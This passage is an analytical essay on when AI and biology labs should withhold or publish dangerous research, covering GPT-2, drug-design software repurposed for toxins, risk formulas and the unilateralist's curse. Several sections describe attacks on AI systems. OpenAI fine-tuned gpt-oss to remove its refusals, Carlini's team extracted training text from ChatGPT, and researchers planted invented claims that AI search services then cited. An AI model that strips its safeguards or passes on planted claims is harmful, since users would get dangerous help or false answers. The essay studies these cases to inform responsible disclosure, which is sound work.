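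Reasons for withholding research are most useful when they are specific enough for others to test and refute, which a reference to "safety implications" is not. The California scientists, for example, said that no available antitoxin worked, and other scientists could test that claim and refute it.

Zhang and EFF both wanted OpenAI to say when it would release GPT-2. A date is easy to enforce, but it doesn't show that the delay is for safety. DeepMind's embargo also reportedly ended after a set time, six months, and its purpose was commercial. A condition linked to the danger, such as a repaired flaw or a working treatment, is better evidence of caution than a date.

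Outside reviewers help only if they can see the withheld material and can disagree publicly. The agencies in the toxin case heard the argument for secrecy in advance, but this did not expose the error, because the claim needed another laboratory test. Reviewers asked only whether the precaution seems sensible will often say yes.

Sacrifice is the hardest of these signs to fake. A company that gives up sales or a head start to avoid a risk probably believes in the risk. But a company that gives up nothing may also be sincere, because caution is sometimes profitable. Anthropic gained attention and grateful partners by restricting Mythos Preview, and the software flaws were still real.

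It also helps to check whether a lab publishes findings that embarrass it. In November 2019 OpenAI reported that it had found very little misuse of GPT-2, which weakened its case for having withheld the model. DeepMind researchers described managers who were reluctant to release papers that made Gemini look worse than its competitors, which fear of misuse would not explain.

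## How is the misuse risk of a single publication estimated?

A lab can be sincere about a danger and still misjudge its size, as the California scientists did with their toxin. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what someone would need to know to judge it more accurately. They ask whether publishing a piece of research will help people who want to misuse it more than it helps those trying to stop them. They leave out accidents, and they also leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as faster scientific progress, so a paper that fails their test might still be worth publishing.

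### What attackers and defenders gain

An attacker gains nothing from a paper if he would have had the knowledge anyway, by working it out himself or getting it from other attackers. People often made this point about GPT-2, since a government that runs propaganda campaigns may employ researchers who could build a text generator without help. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all the likely wrongdoers, many of whom have little talent or computing power to draw on, and not just the most capable.

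The attacker must also be able to use what he reads. Some publications contain everything needed to do harm, while others are useless without expensive equipment and much more knowledge. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. A new idea mostly helps experts who were already close to discovering it, code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

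Defenders may also have already known about the risk that a publication reveals. A warning helps them a lot if it reveals one hidden weakness among many, but very little if there is only one obvious way to misuse the technology. In AI, the defender is sometimes a company like Facebook, which employs many researchers and may be more likely than anyone else to make the discovery independently. If the warning is news to defenders, its value depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

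Some knowledge also works for both sides. The design of a system for detecting fake text can show a forger how to avoid detection.

### Why software flaws are a poor guide to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that people on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed their ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a security term. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who replicated the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, and that OpenAI's delay of several months seemed excessive by comparison.

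The comparison works badly for many harms from AI. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The table compares that kind of fraud with a flaw in a website.

| | Flaw in a website | Imitated voice on the telephone |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it themselves? | Often, because flaws are plentiful | Few outside AI research could invent the method |
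| Is there a fix? | Usually, within weeks | Only partial ones, since people know each other by voice |
| How does the fix spread? | The owner changes the code once | Millions of people change their habits |
| Does detection help? | Less needed once the flaw is gone | Perhaps, but somebody would have to monitor calls |

Detection can also fail for technical reasons. Grover generates fake news articles, and its detector had more trouble spotting them once a first pass had filtered out the most recognizable ones. The detector recovered only after training on many of the articles that had got through.

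Flaws can also be hard to fix in fields other than AI. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the custom of his own field, where publishing a flaw gets it fixed, but locks can't be updated the way software can, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys.

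Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from general features of AI rather than from a count of actual attacks. Their conclusion also applies less well to some of the most worrying AI research of 2026, on models that find flaws in ordinary software, because maintainers can patch those flaws. Some open-source projects, however, struggled to keep up with the flaws Anthropic reported.

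They also advise researchers to judge a whole line of work instead of a single paper, because later research can remove a model's weaknesses. GPT-2 was hard to steer, for example, but CTRL and Grover had already begun to solve that problem.

### Carlini's rule

In *Why I attack*, Nicholas Carlini (2024) starts by considering how easily a flaw in a computer system can be patched, if at all. The easier it is to patch, the longer he would wait before going public. If nobody can patch it, he would publish at once.

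Carlini and his colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of the text it had learned from, and gave OpenAI 90 days to change the system before they published. They published an attack on Glaze without waiting. Glaze is a tool that alters artists' pictures slightly so that AI companies can't usefully train on them, and an improved version can't protect copies that other people have already downloaded. Each day of delay would have led more artists to rely on a defence that didn't work. Carlini did show the tool's makers a draft so that they could check it for errors.

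Carlini's rule looks like the opposite of Shevlane and Dafoe's view, in which the lack of a fix counts against publication. The difference is whether potential victims can avoid the harm once they know about it. An artist who learns that Glaze is broken can stop posting pictures, but a person who learns that software can imitate voices still has to answer the phone. Carlini's rule is right for a product that people can choose not to use, but it would be wrong for a new virus.

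One of his own cases fits this reading. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a flaw in the university's enrolment system that would have let him withdraw other students from their courses. The flaw could in principle have been patched, but the people who built the system were long gone. Students had to use the system and no other university was likely to adopt it, so going public would have protected nobody, and he kept quiet for four years.

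The rule is hardest to accept for widely used encryption. Carlini would quickly publish a way to break it, because attackers may already have stored copies of encrypted files and delay would let them collect more. But publication would also show everyone who holds such files how to read them. In late 2026, American officials took a middle course by urging a faster switch to new encryption without publishing the discoveries that worried them.

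### A simple expression

None of these authors gives a formula, but their factors fit into a short one:

counterfactual risk = n × p × H × t

Here n is the number of attempts per month that use the publication, and p is how much the publication raises each attempt's chance of success. For an attempt that nobody would otherwise have made, p is the whole chance of success. H is the harm from one success, and t is the replication window, the number of months until attackers could have got the same thing from someone else.

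Suppose a publication would assist two attempts at misuse a month and raise each attempt's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and that each success would cost its victims $1 million. (These numbers are invented.) The expected harm is 2 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $100,000 a month. If other researchers will reproduce and release the result in three months anyway, publishing now adds $300,000 of expected harm. If they will need three years, it adds $3.6 million.

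The window therefore changes the estimate twelvefold, but an error in the number of attempts could easily change it as much. OpenAI watched for misuse of GPT-2 for nine months and saw only a few explicit plans, so it had almost no data for estimating the number of attempts. The window is also hard to predict. Outsiders took 63 days to rebuild the quantum circuits that Google had withheld.

In the example so far, defenders can do nothing. Suppose instead that they can stop these attacks completely, but only six months after they learn of the problem. Suppose also that the next team to make the discovery will publish it without warning anyone.

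| What the first team does | Others publish after 3 months | Others publish after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes now | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Warns defenders privately | $300,000 | $0 |
| Tells nobody | $600,000 | $600,000 |

If the team publishes now, attackers have six months before the fix is ready. If it tells nobody, attackers get the same six months later, because defenders start work only when the second team publishes. A private warning lets defenders start early, which is the argument for coordinated disclosure. This argument holds only if a fix is possible and there is someone to make it. Otherwise, a private warning achieves nothing and the earlier figures of $300,000 and $3.6 million apply.

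Shevlane and Dafoe would object to t. They think researchers should ignore the possibility that somebody else will publish soon, and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". To see why, suppose that in the example a dozen labs have the same result, there is no fix, and each expects another to publish within three months. Each lab counts only $300,000 of harm from its own release, so no lab's estimate includes the $3.6 million they would prevent if they all held back for three years.

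Leaving out t altogether would also be misleading, because a lab that withholds something its rivals will release next month prevents very little harm by itself. The expression estimates how much misuse risk one publication adds, given what other people will do, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe ask what everyone should do, which is a question about norms.

### Forty thousand toxic molecules

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, the American company that Ekins runs. A Swiss government institute had invited the company to tell a security conference how someone could misuse drug-design software. Urbina took a program that proposes new medicines and changed it to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve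 agent VX and many unknown ones that it predicted would be more toxic.

According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line and decided not to narrow down the list or test anything. They published the general idea but let only the journal's reviewers see the details of the method. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that the Swiss institute approved the text before submission and that the editor and reviewers then cut more of it.

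They also withheld the list of molecules. Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) reports that Urbina stored it encrypted on a computer with no internet connection. When White House officials asked for a copy, Ekins refused, as he had refused other scientists. He feared that chemists would look for the molecules that were easiest to make.

Urbina and Ekins published their commentary because they thought other people could do the same with public data and might already have done it. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes their hope that the commentary would be "a wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs. They recommended better ethical training, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and giving outsiders access to such models through a programming interface.

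Some experts thought the danger was exaggerated. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Radiolab that an idea for a molecule is a long way from a weapon, and that scientists have often failed even when modifying known chemicals. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that such software was open to misuse but said specialists had known this for years. He thought attackers had little need for new nerve agents because the old ones were deadly enough. He worried more that frightening headlines would lead to rules that hindered medical research without making anyone safer.

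Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University was less reassured, telling Scientific American that producing so many candidates so quickly could still help someone make a weapon faster. Nobody knows how many of the candidates would work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect the software, but not that the new molecules are toxic.

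For the commentary, p was probably very small. Anyone able to make and use a nerve agent could almost certainly have managed the computing, and the computing alone would not have given anyone a weapon. But H is enormous, so a small p is not enough to dismiss the risk, and newspaper coverage around the world may have raised n. Ekins himself told Radiolab that it was "bad enough" to have put the article out.

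Withholding the list was an easier decision than publishing the commentary. The warning was just as clear without the list, which might have saved a capable chemist some work. The benefit of the warning is harder to judge. In his slides, Ekins lists briefings for the White House and several other government bodies, but briefing officials does not in itself protect anyone. He also says that publishing led to more engagement with the problem, then asks whether the commentary should have been published at all.

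### Attacking gpt-oss before releasing it

Urbina and his colleagues had only a rough idea of what their commentary would add to an attacker's abilities. In 2025 OpenAI tried to measure this kind of effect before it released the weights of two language models called gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether someone could retrain the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what openly available models could do in biology. A model has High capability in biology if it gives beginners meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

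Developers of downloadable models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that an attacker can train the refusals away, so they took the role of the attacker. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team with at least a million dollars' worth of computing, able to retrain gpt-oss but not to build a similar model from scratch.

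The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in security competitions. They compared these versions with three downloadable Chinese models and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

| | Compared with o3 | Compared with other downloadable models |
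|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the best, often by little |
| Biology, four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | All scored zero without hints | Not compared |

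The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but on a live system so many failures would probably reveal the attack.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The company released gpt-oss in August 2025, but not the retrained versions. Wallace and colleagues described their method only in general terms, because they thought a general description would help other developers run similar tests while giving attackers little.

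The team did not retrain the Chinese models, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. But the team also used little training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The tests measured only skills that an attack would require, so they give some idea of p, the added chance of success, but not of how many people would try.

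The company also had an interest in a result that allowed the release. SecureBio's part in the testing offers some reassurance, as does the company's decision to publish scores on which gpt-oss beat other downloadable models. Results like these become outdated quickly. Eight months later, Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking, so a developer can't rely on an old comparison when it releases a new model.

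### When the threat already exists

Urbina's team and OpenAI both argued, in part, that others already had what they were about to reveal. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) makes the same argument about AI search, in which a chatbot looks things up on the web and cites its sources. The researchers invented a scientific concept and posted articles about it on ordinary public websites. Within a week, 8 of 10 AI search services were citing the articles.

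Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their findings to plant false claims. Their first reason for publishing is that companies already sell this service. They surveyed 13 firms that advertised help getting clients into AI answers. As a test, they also paid a firm $14 to promote another invented topic. The firm put up 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, had cited one and repeated its made-up details.

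They also argue that defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, and that nobody could judge how serious the problem is without them. They reported their findings to all ten services, and six replied that they would take the findings into account. They are withholding the templates they used to write the posts and any tools that would make such manipulation easier.

Liu and colleagues offer better evidence than a general statement that bad actors could already do this, because they bought the service and watched it work. The firm also posted on five websites, four of which the researchers had separately found to be frequent sources for AI search, so it seems to have known much of what the paper would reveal. But this was one purchase from one firm, and the researchers did not verify what the 13 firms in their survey advertised or test any defences. The strongest reason to publish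 is that a handful of companies run the AI search services and could each change how their system selects sources, which is much easier than changing the public's habits.

A publication adds little misuse risk when the people who might misuse it can already get the same thing about as cheaply and easily. A method known only to a secret government programme is not available to petty criminals, and a method that takes an expert a month is not equivalent to a program that anyone can run. Authors should therefore compare each item they plan to release with what is already available. In 2022, for example, drug-design software was widely available, but Urbina's list of molecules was not.

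Judging each model only by how much danger it adds can hide a large cumulative increase. Suppose each of ten downloadable models scores 3 points higher on a test of dangerous knowledge than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet together they have raised the highest score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as what it adds. OpenAI's question about High capability addresses absolute danger, because the answer does not depend on what competitors have already released.

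## How should the effect on norms be weighed against the misuse risk?

A developer that counts only the danger its own model adds ignores the release's effect on other developers, who will see it and may do the same. The developer has to compare the two effects on a common scale only when they favour different choices.

### A rule for comparing options

Two papers from July 2026 model part of this problem mathematically. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, ranks four ways of releasing a model, from access on the developer's own servers to weights with hardly any restrictions. He scores each by its benefits over time, minus its harms and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, ask how long a lab should let defenders use a model before everyone else gets it, weighing the gain in security against what is lost by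 waiting.

Neither formula has a term for what other labs learn from the choice. The rule below adds one. It is a reconstruction, not a published formula:

value of an option = B − R + (Δp × N)

B is the direct benefit of the option and R is its counterfactual risk. Δp is the change the option causes in the chance that a norm takes hold, and N is the norm's value if it does. The last term is negative when the option makes a good norm less likely or a bad one more likely. Any units work as long as the researcher uses them throughout and measures every option against the same alternative.

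Withholding a model delays some people more than others, so the benefit and misuse risk of releasing it can be surprising. Commey assumes that capable attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute for a restricted model, for example by theft or from a foreign competitor, and that ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years. After a year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would then have a substitute. Releasing the model at once would give access to the remaining 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders. But it would also help nearly all the casual criminals, who have almost no other way to get such a model, so Commey does not conclude that release is better.

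### Two invented cases

Suppose a lab has a model that writes product reviews. Withholding it would deprive users and researchers of 10 units of benefit and prevent 2 units of harm from fake reviews. On direct effects alone, the lab should publish, because withholding loses 8 units. But the lab hopes that withholding will help start a norm of caution worth 1,000 units. Since 8 is 0.8% of 1,000, withholding is the better choice if it raises the chance of the norm by more than 0.8 percentage points. For example, raising the chance from 20% to 21% is worth 10 units, for a net gain of 2.

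In the other case, a researcher wants to publish a dangerous result to defend a norm of openness, also worth 1,000 units. Apart from its effect on the norm, publishing would do 50 units more harm than good, so it is justified only if it raises the chance that the norm survives by more than 5 percentage points.

A benefit to the norm that exceeds the expected harm from misuse is not enough to justify publishing a result if the researcher has a less harmful way to support the norm. Suppose each percentage point added to the chance that a norm of openness takes hold is worth 10 units, and publishing the result would cause 50 units of expected harm. If publication would raise the chance by 6 points, its net value is 60 − 50 = 10. An essay that gives the reasons for openness but leaves out the result might raise the chance by 4 points and harm nobody, which is worth 40. Publishing the result would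 be better than publishing the essay only if it were expected to raise the chance by over 5 points more.

In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and printed it (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but they wanted to undermine nuclear secrecy because they thought it let a small elite make policy without public scrutiny. Under the rule, they would have had to show that an article against secrecy without the mechanism would have achieved much less. They could have argued that only printing the mechanism would prove that outsiders can work out such secrets, but a few physicists could have read the full version and publicly confirmed that the staff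 had worked it out.

### What is a norm worth?

The figure of 1,000 depends on how many results are dangerous and how much harm delay prevents. Suppose labs will apply a norm of caution to 100 results over the next decade, and delaying each one loses 2 units of benefit, or 200 in all. If two of the results are dangerous and delay prevents 600 units of harm from each, the norm is worth 1,200 − 200 = 1,000. If those two would do only half as much harm, it is worth 400. If none of the 100 is dangerous, it is worth −200, and a lab that helps to establish it does net harm.

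This calculation depends on the beliefs about future needs that Whittlestone and Ovadya described. It also depends on how well labs can tell dangerous results from harmless ones, since the loss would be 4 units instead of 200 if the norm delayed only the two dangerous results.

A small change in these guesses can reverse a decision. The table shows how much each choice would have to raise the chance that the norm takes hold to be justified.

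| Value of the norm | Withholding the review model (net cost 8) | Publishing the dangerous result (net cost 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 points | 50 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.08 points | 0.5 points |

Nobody can measure a change of 0.08 points in the chance of a norm, so anyone who is free to choose N can justify almost anything by making it large enough. Commey's model has a similar weakness, even though it has no norm term. Each of the four policies is best under some assumptions, and how often each one is best depends strongly on the range of assumptions Commey allows.

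The people estimating N may also have something to gain from the result. In Commey's account, a private lab maximizes its profit minus only the share of the harm it bears. A lab that profits from secrecy will find it easy to believe that a norm of caution is worth 10,000, and one that profits from free publicity may believe the same of a norm of openness. It is safer to have someone outside the lab estimate N before anyone works out which choice the estimate would support.

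### How much can one decision change?

Δp is the hardest number to estimate, but breaking it into steps helps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that other labs notice the decision and understand the reason for it, a 20% chance that a second lab then follows, and a 10% chance that this leads the rest to follow. Multiplying these gives a Δp of 1 percentage point, which is just enough to justify withholding the review model. If any one of the three probabilities were half as large, Δp would be too small to justify it.

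The first step depends on visibility. OpenAI publicized its decision in 2019, and according to The Decoder, Jack Clark told the US Congress that June that staged release was a prototype for responsible norms. But visibility doesn't help if people misread the decision, and Δp may be negative if they take it for a publicity stunt.

The reputation of whoever makes a disclosure decision affects whether others follow it. Leahy changed his mind after talking to someone from an institute he admired. EFF saw the same influence as a danger, complaining that OpenAI's decision threatened open publication because researchers otherwise respected the company. A famous lab should therefore expect its decision to affect norms more than an unknown student's would, whether it publishes or withholds.

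How much a disclosure decision changes norms depends on timing and on how close the field is to a tipping point. A lab that acts before habits have settled has more to influence, but colleagues are less likely to believe in the danger. A single lab's decision can have a large effect if one more participant would set off a cascade, as in Granovetter's model of riots, but it may achieve nothing if five more are needed. A lab can find out how close the field is by asking its competitors what they would do if it went first.

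One lab can also influence others by changing their incentives, without any norm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that divide their resources among research, customers and safety. Labs in a race put 50% into research, and the industry faces a 75% risk from a shared hazard. If one lab cuts its research to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. The model is about the speed of research, not disclosure, but it suggests that one careful lab can do little if its competitors respond only to incentives.

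### Cheaper ways to influence a norm

The lab with the review model could also release it with the results of a misuse test, having stated in advance which result would have made it withhold the model. Suppose this takes 1 unit of staff time and raises the chance of the norm by 0.7 points. This option would then be worth 7 − 1 = 6, compared with 2 for withholding the model, even though withholding is more dramatic.

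Several other measures cost outsiders little or nothing:

- agreeing with one other lab to act together before announcing anything
- delaying for a short period with a published end date
- asking an outside reviewer to comment publicly on the decision
- withholding only the most dangerous component and releasing the rest

Disclosure decisions that require little sacrifice won't always be enough to set a norm. Colleagues may take a lab more seriously if it gives something up, and people seldom remember a well-documented routine release. But a lab that chooses to give up a lot should be able to say which less demanding option it considered and why that would have failed.

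### Choices that nobody can take back

A lab can later publish research it has withheld, but it cannot withdraw research that people have already copied. Crootof calls this the Pandora's Box problem and thinks it favours nondisclosure, especially as nobody can predict how people will adapt or misuse a system. She adds that a strong version of this argument would paralyze researchers and hold back useful technology, because it applies to nearly everything they make.

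How much weight a lab should give to the irreversibility of publication depends on what it will learn by waiting. Suppose a result has an even chance of being worth 30 units or doing 20 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 5 on average. Suppose also that waiting six months would reduce the value of a good result to 26. If the lab learns in that time whether the result is good or harmful, it can publish only if the result is good, and waiting is worth half of 26, or 13, on average. If it learns nothing and publishes anyway, waiting is worth 3. So waiting is better than publishing now if the lab has more than a 20% chance of learning which kind of result it has within six months.

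Delaying publication is just a loss if nobody studies the danger in the meantime. The mistake about California's botulinum toxin was discovered only when another laboratory tested an existing antitoxin against it. Setting an end date for the delay doesn't solve this unless somebody has the material and the time to test it.

Withholding can also do permanent damage. A student who needed a withheld model may graduate without it, and a patient may die while a useful method stays private. The main version of Commey's model sets the one-time cost of controlled access at zero, but Commey notes that it could be higher if, for example, someone hacked the provider or a government took control of it. Norms can be hard to reverse too. If companies come to expect that they can withhold whatever they call dangerous, publishing one withheld paper will not change that expectation.

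### Twenty groups and one release

Suppose 20 groups have independently made the same dangerous discovery. Each means well and estimates the harm carefully, but each has a 5% chance of underestimating it badly enough to publish. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one publishes.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even though nobody in the example is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone, and the more groups there are, the more optimistic that group is likely to be. The table also shows what happens if a norm makes every group half as likely to publish.

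| Groups able to publish | Chance of release if each has a 5% chance | If each has a 2.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |

The real figures would be lower than these if the groups read the same papers and so tend to make the same mistakes.

A norm of withholding gains value as more groups adopt it. If one of the 20 groups promises never to publish, the chance of release falls by about 2 points, from 64% to 62%. If 19 have already promised and the last one does too, it falls by 5 points, from 5% to zero. The last holdouts matter most here because any one of them can undo the others' restraint by publishing, whereas in the threshold models the first followers mattered most because they brought in the others. This is another reason a norm of caution is more promising among a few large labs than among hundreds of university departments.

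The same arithmetic can also lead to too little publication. Suppose 20 labs plan a joint report on attacks they have seen, and any one of them can veto it. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking the report too dangerous, there is a 64% chance that a useful report never appears. Bostrom and colleagues count such vetoes as part of the unilateralist's curse.

### The principle of conformity

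Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for situations where people who care about the common good could each act alone. Under it, each person should become less willing to do so, enough that the group as a whole acts neither too often nor too rarely. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

The natural first step is for the groups to talk to each other and pool their evidence, but when a discovery is dangerous, they may disagree about whether to share that evidence.

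If researchers who could publish the same work cannot talk to each other, each can still correct for the unilateralist's curse alone. A careful bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks the item is worth, because she will tend to win when she has overestimated it. Similarly, a researcher can ask what publication is probably worth if everyone else who could publish has decided not to. In one simple version of the model, where the typical error in an estimate is 1, the only person able to publish should do so whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two people able to publish, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Few researchers could put such numbers on a real paper, but they can require more evidence that publishing is beneficial when many others could publish the same thing.

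Researchers can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide whether to publish. The group may have an institution for this. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons, several scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such risks and take outside advice. If there is no such institution, the people able to publish could vote. A researcher who can't organize a vote can imagine one, and publish only if a majority would probably approve.

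The answer may depend on who votes. Leahy's readers would probably have voted for him to release his copy of GPT-2, but the groups that had built such a model, most of which were holding theirs back, might well have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues also see a problem with limiting the vote to those who have built something, because this leaves out everyone who could have built it but thought it a bad idea and never tried, and everyone who would have to live with the consequences.

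Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had decided by imagining a vote among his colleagues, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the others, and that a wider group of voters might have supported him. They concede that the unilateralist's curse may even have done good in the past, when scholars deferred too much to authority. They suspect that this is less true of modern science, which rewards people for being first.

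*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an online forum, argues against a general principle of conformity because people already have plenty of reasons to conform, including loyalty, fear of punishment and the need for funding. It recommends arguing from the specific harm a disclosure would do instead. The essay accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but says that people in those fields already understand the danger and that well-meaning individuals are at most a small part of that danger.

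The events of 2019 partly support both sides. Well-meaning students and companies ended OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 by acting on their own, as the unilateralist's curse would lead one to expect. But nobody has shown that the models they released did any harm, so they may have been right to release them.

A commenter on the essay points out that the model assumes everyone wants the same thing, but Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers exposed. This point matters more for commercial AI. A researcher who imagines a vote should therefore not count a company's silence as a vote for secrecy unless the company gave something up by staying silent.

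### Three positions

A lab could accept this whole calculation and still decide to ignore part of it. There are at least three defensible views of how much norm effects should count.

| Position | The review model | The dangerous result |
|---|---|---|
| Count norm effects fully | Withhold if this adds over 0.8 points | Publish if this adds over 5 points more than any harmless alternative |
| Use them only to break ties or add caution | Publish under a strict tie-break; withhold if the lab accepts a small loss for caution's sake | Do not publish |
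| Judge each publication on its own merits | Publish | Do not publish |

Norm effects arguably deserve full weight because they are real consequences of a disclosure decision. If a lab expects its decision to change what ten others do, it would be odd to ignore that change just because the others make their own choices. Shlegeris reasoned this way when he persuaded Leahy that the norm mattered more than the model.

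Shevlane and Dafoe reach a similar conclusion in a different way when they tell researchers to choose what they would want the whole field to do. Researchers can answer that question even if their choice influences nobody. In the case of the review model, answering it means comparing a norm worth 1,000 with no norm, as if the lab's choice determined what the whole field did. This is a good way to work out which norm would be best, but a lab that relies on it for a single decision can end up accepting all the downsides of a norm that nobody else will adopt.

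Some people would use norm effects only as a tie-breaker or a reason for more caution, because they distrust estimates of those effects. They would let a lab delay a harmless model to set an example, but not release a harmful one for that reason. Crootof's discussion of irreversibility comes fairly close to this view, though she does not state it as a rule. But caution can also concentrate control of AI, as Whittlestone and Ovadya warn, and people who count norm effects only in favour of caution assume without argument that this danger is smaller than that of misuse.

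Under Google's 2019 policy, which Whittlestone and Ovadya quote, reviewers judge each publication on its own merits. They consider the scale of the benefits and risks, how unusual the technology is, and whether anything can reduce the harm. Outsiders can check such a decision more easily than a guess about norms. The policy also sets something of an example, since other labs see Google withhold dangerous work and publish the rest. But it doesn't account for the harm that many labs can do together when each publishes because it expects another to do so soon.

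These positions conflict less when a lab can influence the norm without giving up much. Someone who judges the review model purely on its merits can still publish the misuse test with it. The remaining disagreement is about larger sacrifices, and how much justification they need depends on who bears them. A company that gives up its own sales to set an example needs little justification. If it makes students go without a model, it owes them a reason to believe the example will work. It needs far better evidence before it exposes strangers to fraud or worse, because they did not agree to the risk and the harm is usually much more certain than the effect on the norm. A rise of 5 points is a lot to expect from one decision, so it must very rarely be right to publish a harmful result for the sake of a norm.

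### GPT-2, Google's circuits and Mythos Preview

OpenAI could not know in February 2019 how many people would abuse GPT-2, so a short delay was defensible on misuse grounds alone. As the months passed with little sign of misuse, the case for withholding the full model depended more and more on the effect on norms. Shevlane concludes that people who tried to change how AI researchers share their work had some minor successes but made slow progress, which suggests a small positive Δp. EFF would have estimated a negative Δp. OpenAI could probably have achieved much of the effect while depriving fewer people if it had given academics the full model early. The last weeks of the delay are the easiest to defend, because similar models were already public. Withholding GPT-2 then deprived almost nobody, so even a tiny effect on norms would have justified it.

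With Google's hidden quantum circuits, R was close to zero because no machine could run them. Babbush and colleagues gave the difficulty of fixing the weakness as a reason for secrecy, but that is a good reason only if the circuits can stay secret until the weakness is fixed, and Gidney and his colleagues did not expect that. The value of the decision therefore depended on its effect on norms, and Google could have foreseen that secrecy which failed publicly would do little to persuade others to adopt it. When Babbush and Neven announced the decision, they invited others to help develop disclosure norms. They named partners in the cryptocurrency world, but no rival team that designs such circuits. An agreement with one of those teams beforehand would have had little downside, and might have lengthened the delay and set a stronger example.

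Anthropic hardly needed to consider the effect on norms to justify restricting Mythos Preview, and all three positions would have supported the restriction. It had evidence of serious danger and partners who could use the model to repair software. According to Anthropic, one partner bank also used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The effect on other labs is also hard to credit to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, cites a source who said OpenAI was already finalizing a similar model for a small set of companies.

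Landolt and colleagues offer a general reason for giving defenders access to better AI first. An attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. In their model, giving both sides a better AI at the same time still leaves the attacker with fewer steps and can even make the defender worse off, whereas giving it to the defender first offsets the attacker's advantage. They used a panel of language models to estimate what each side could do with AI, so their figures are rough.

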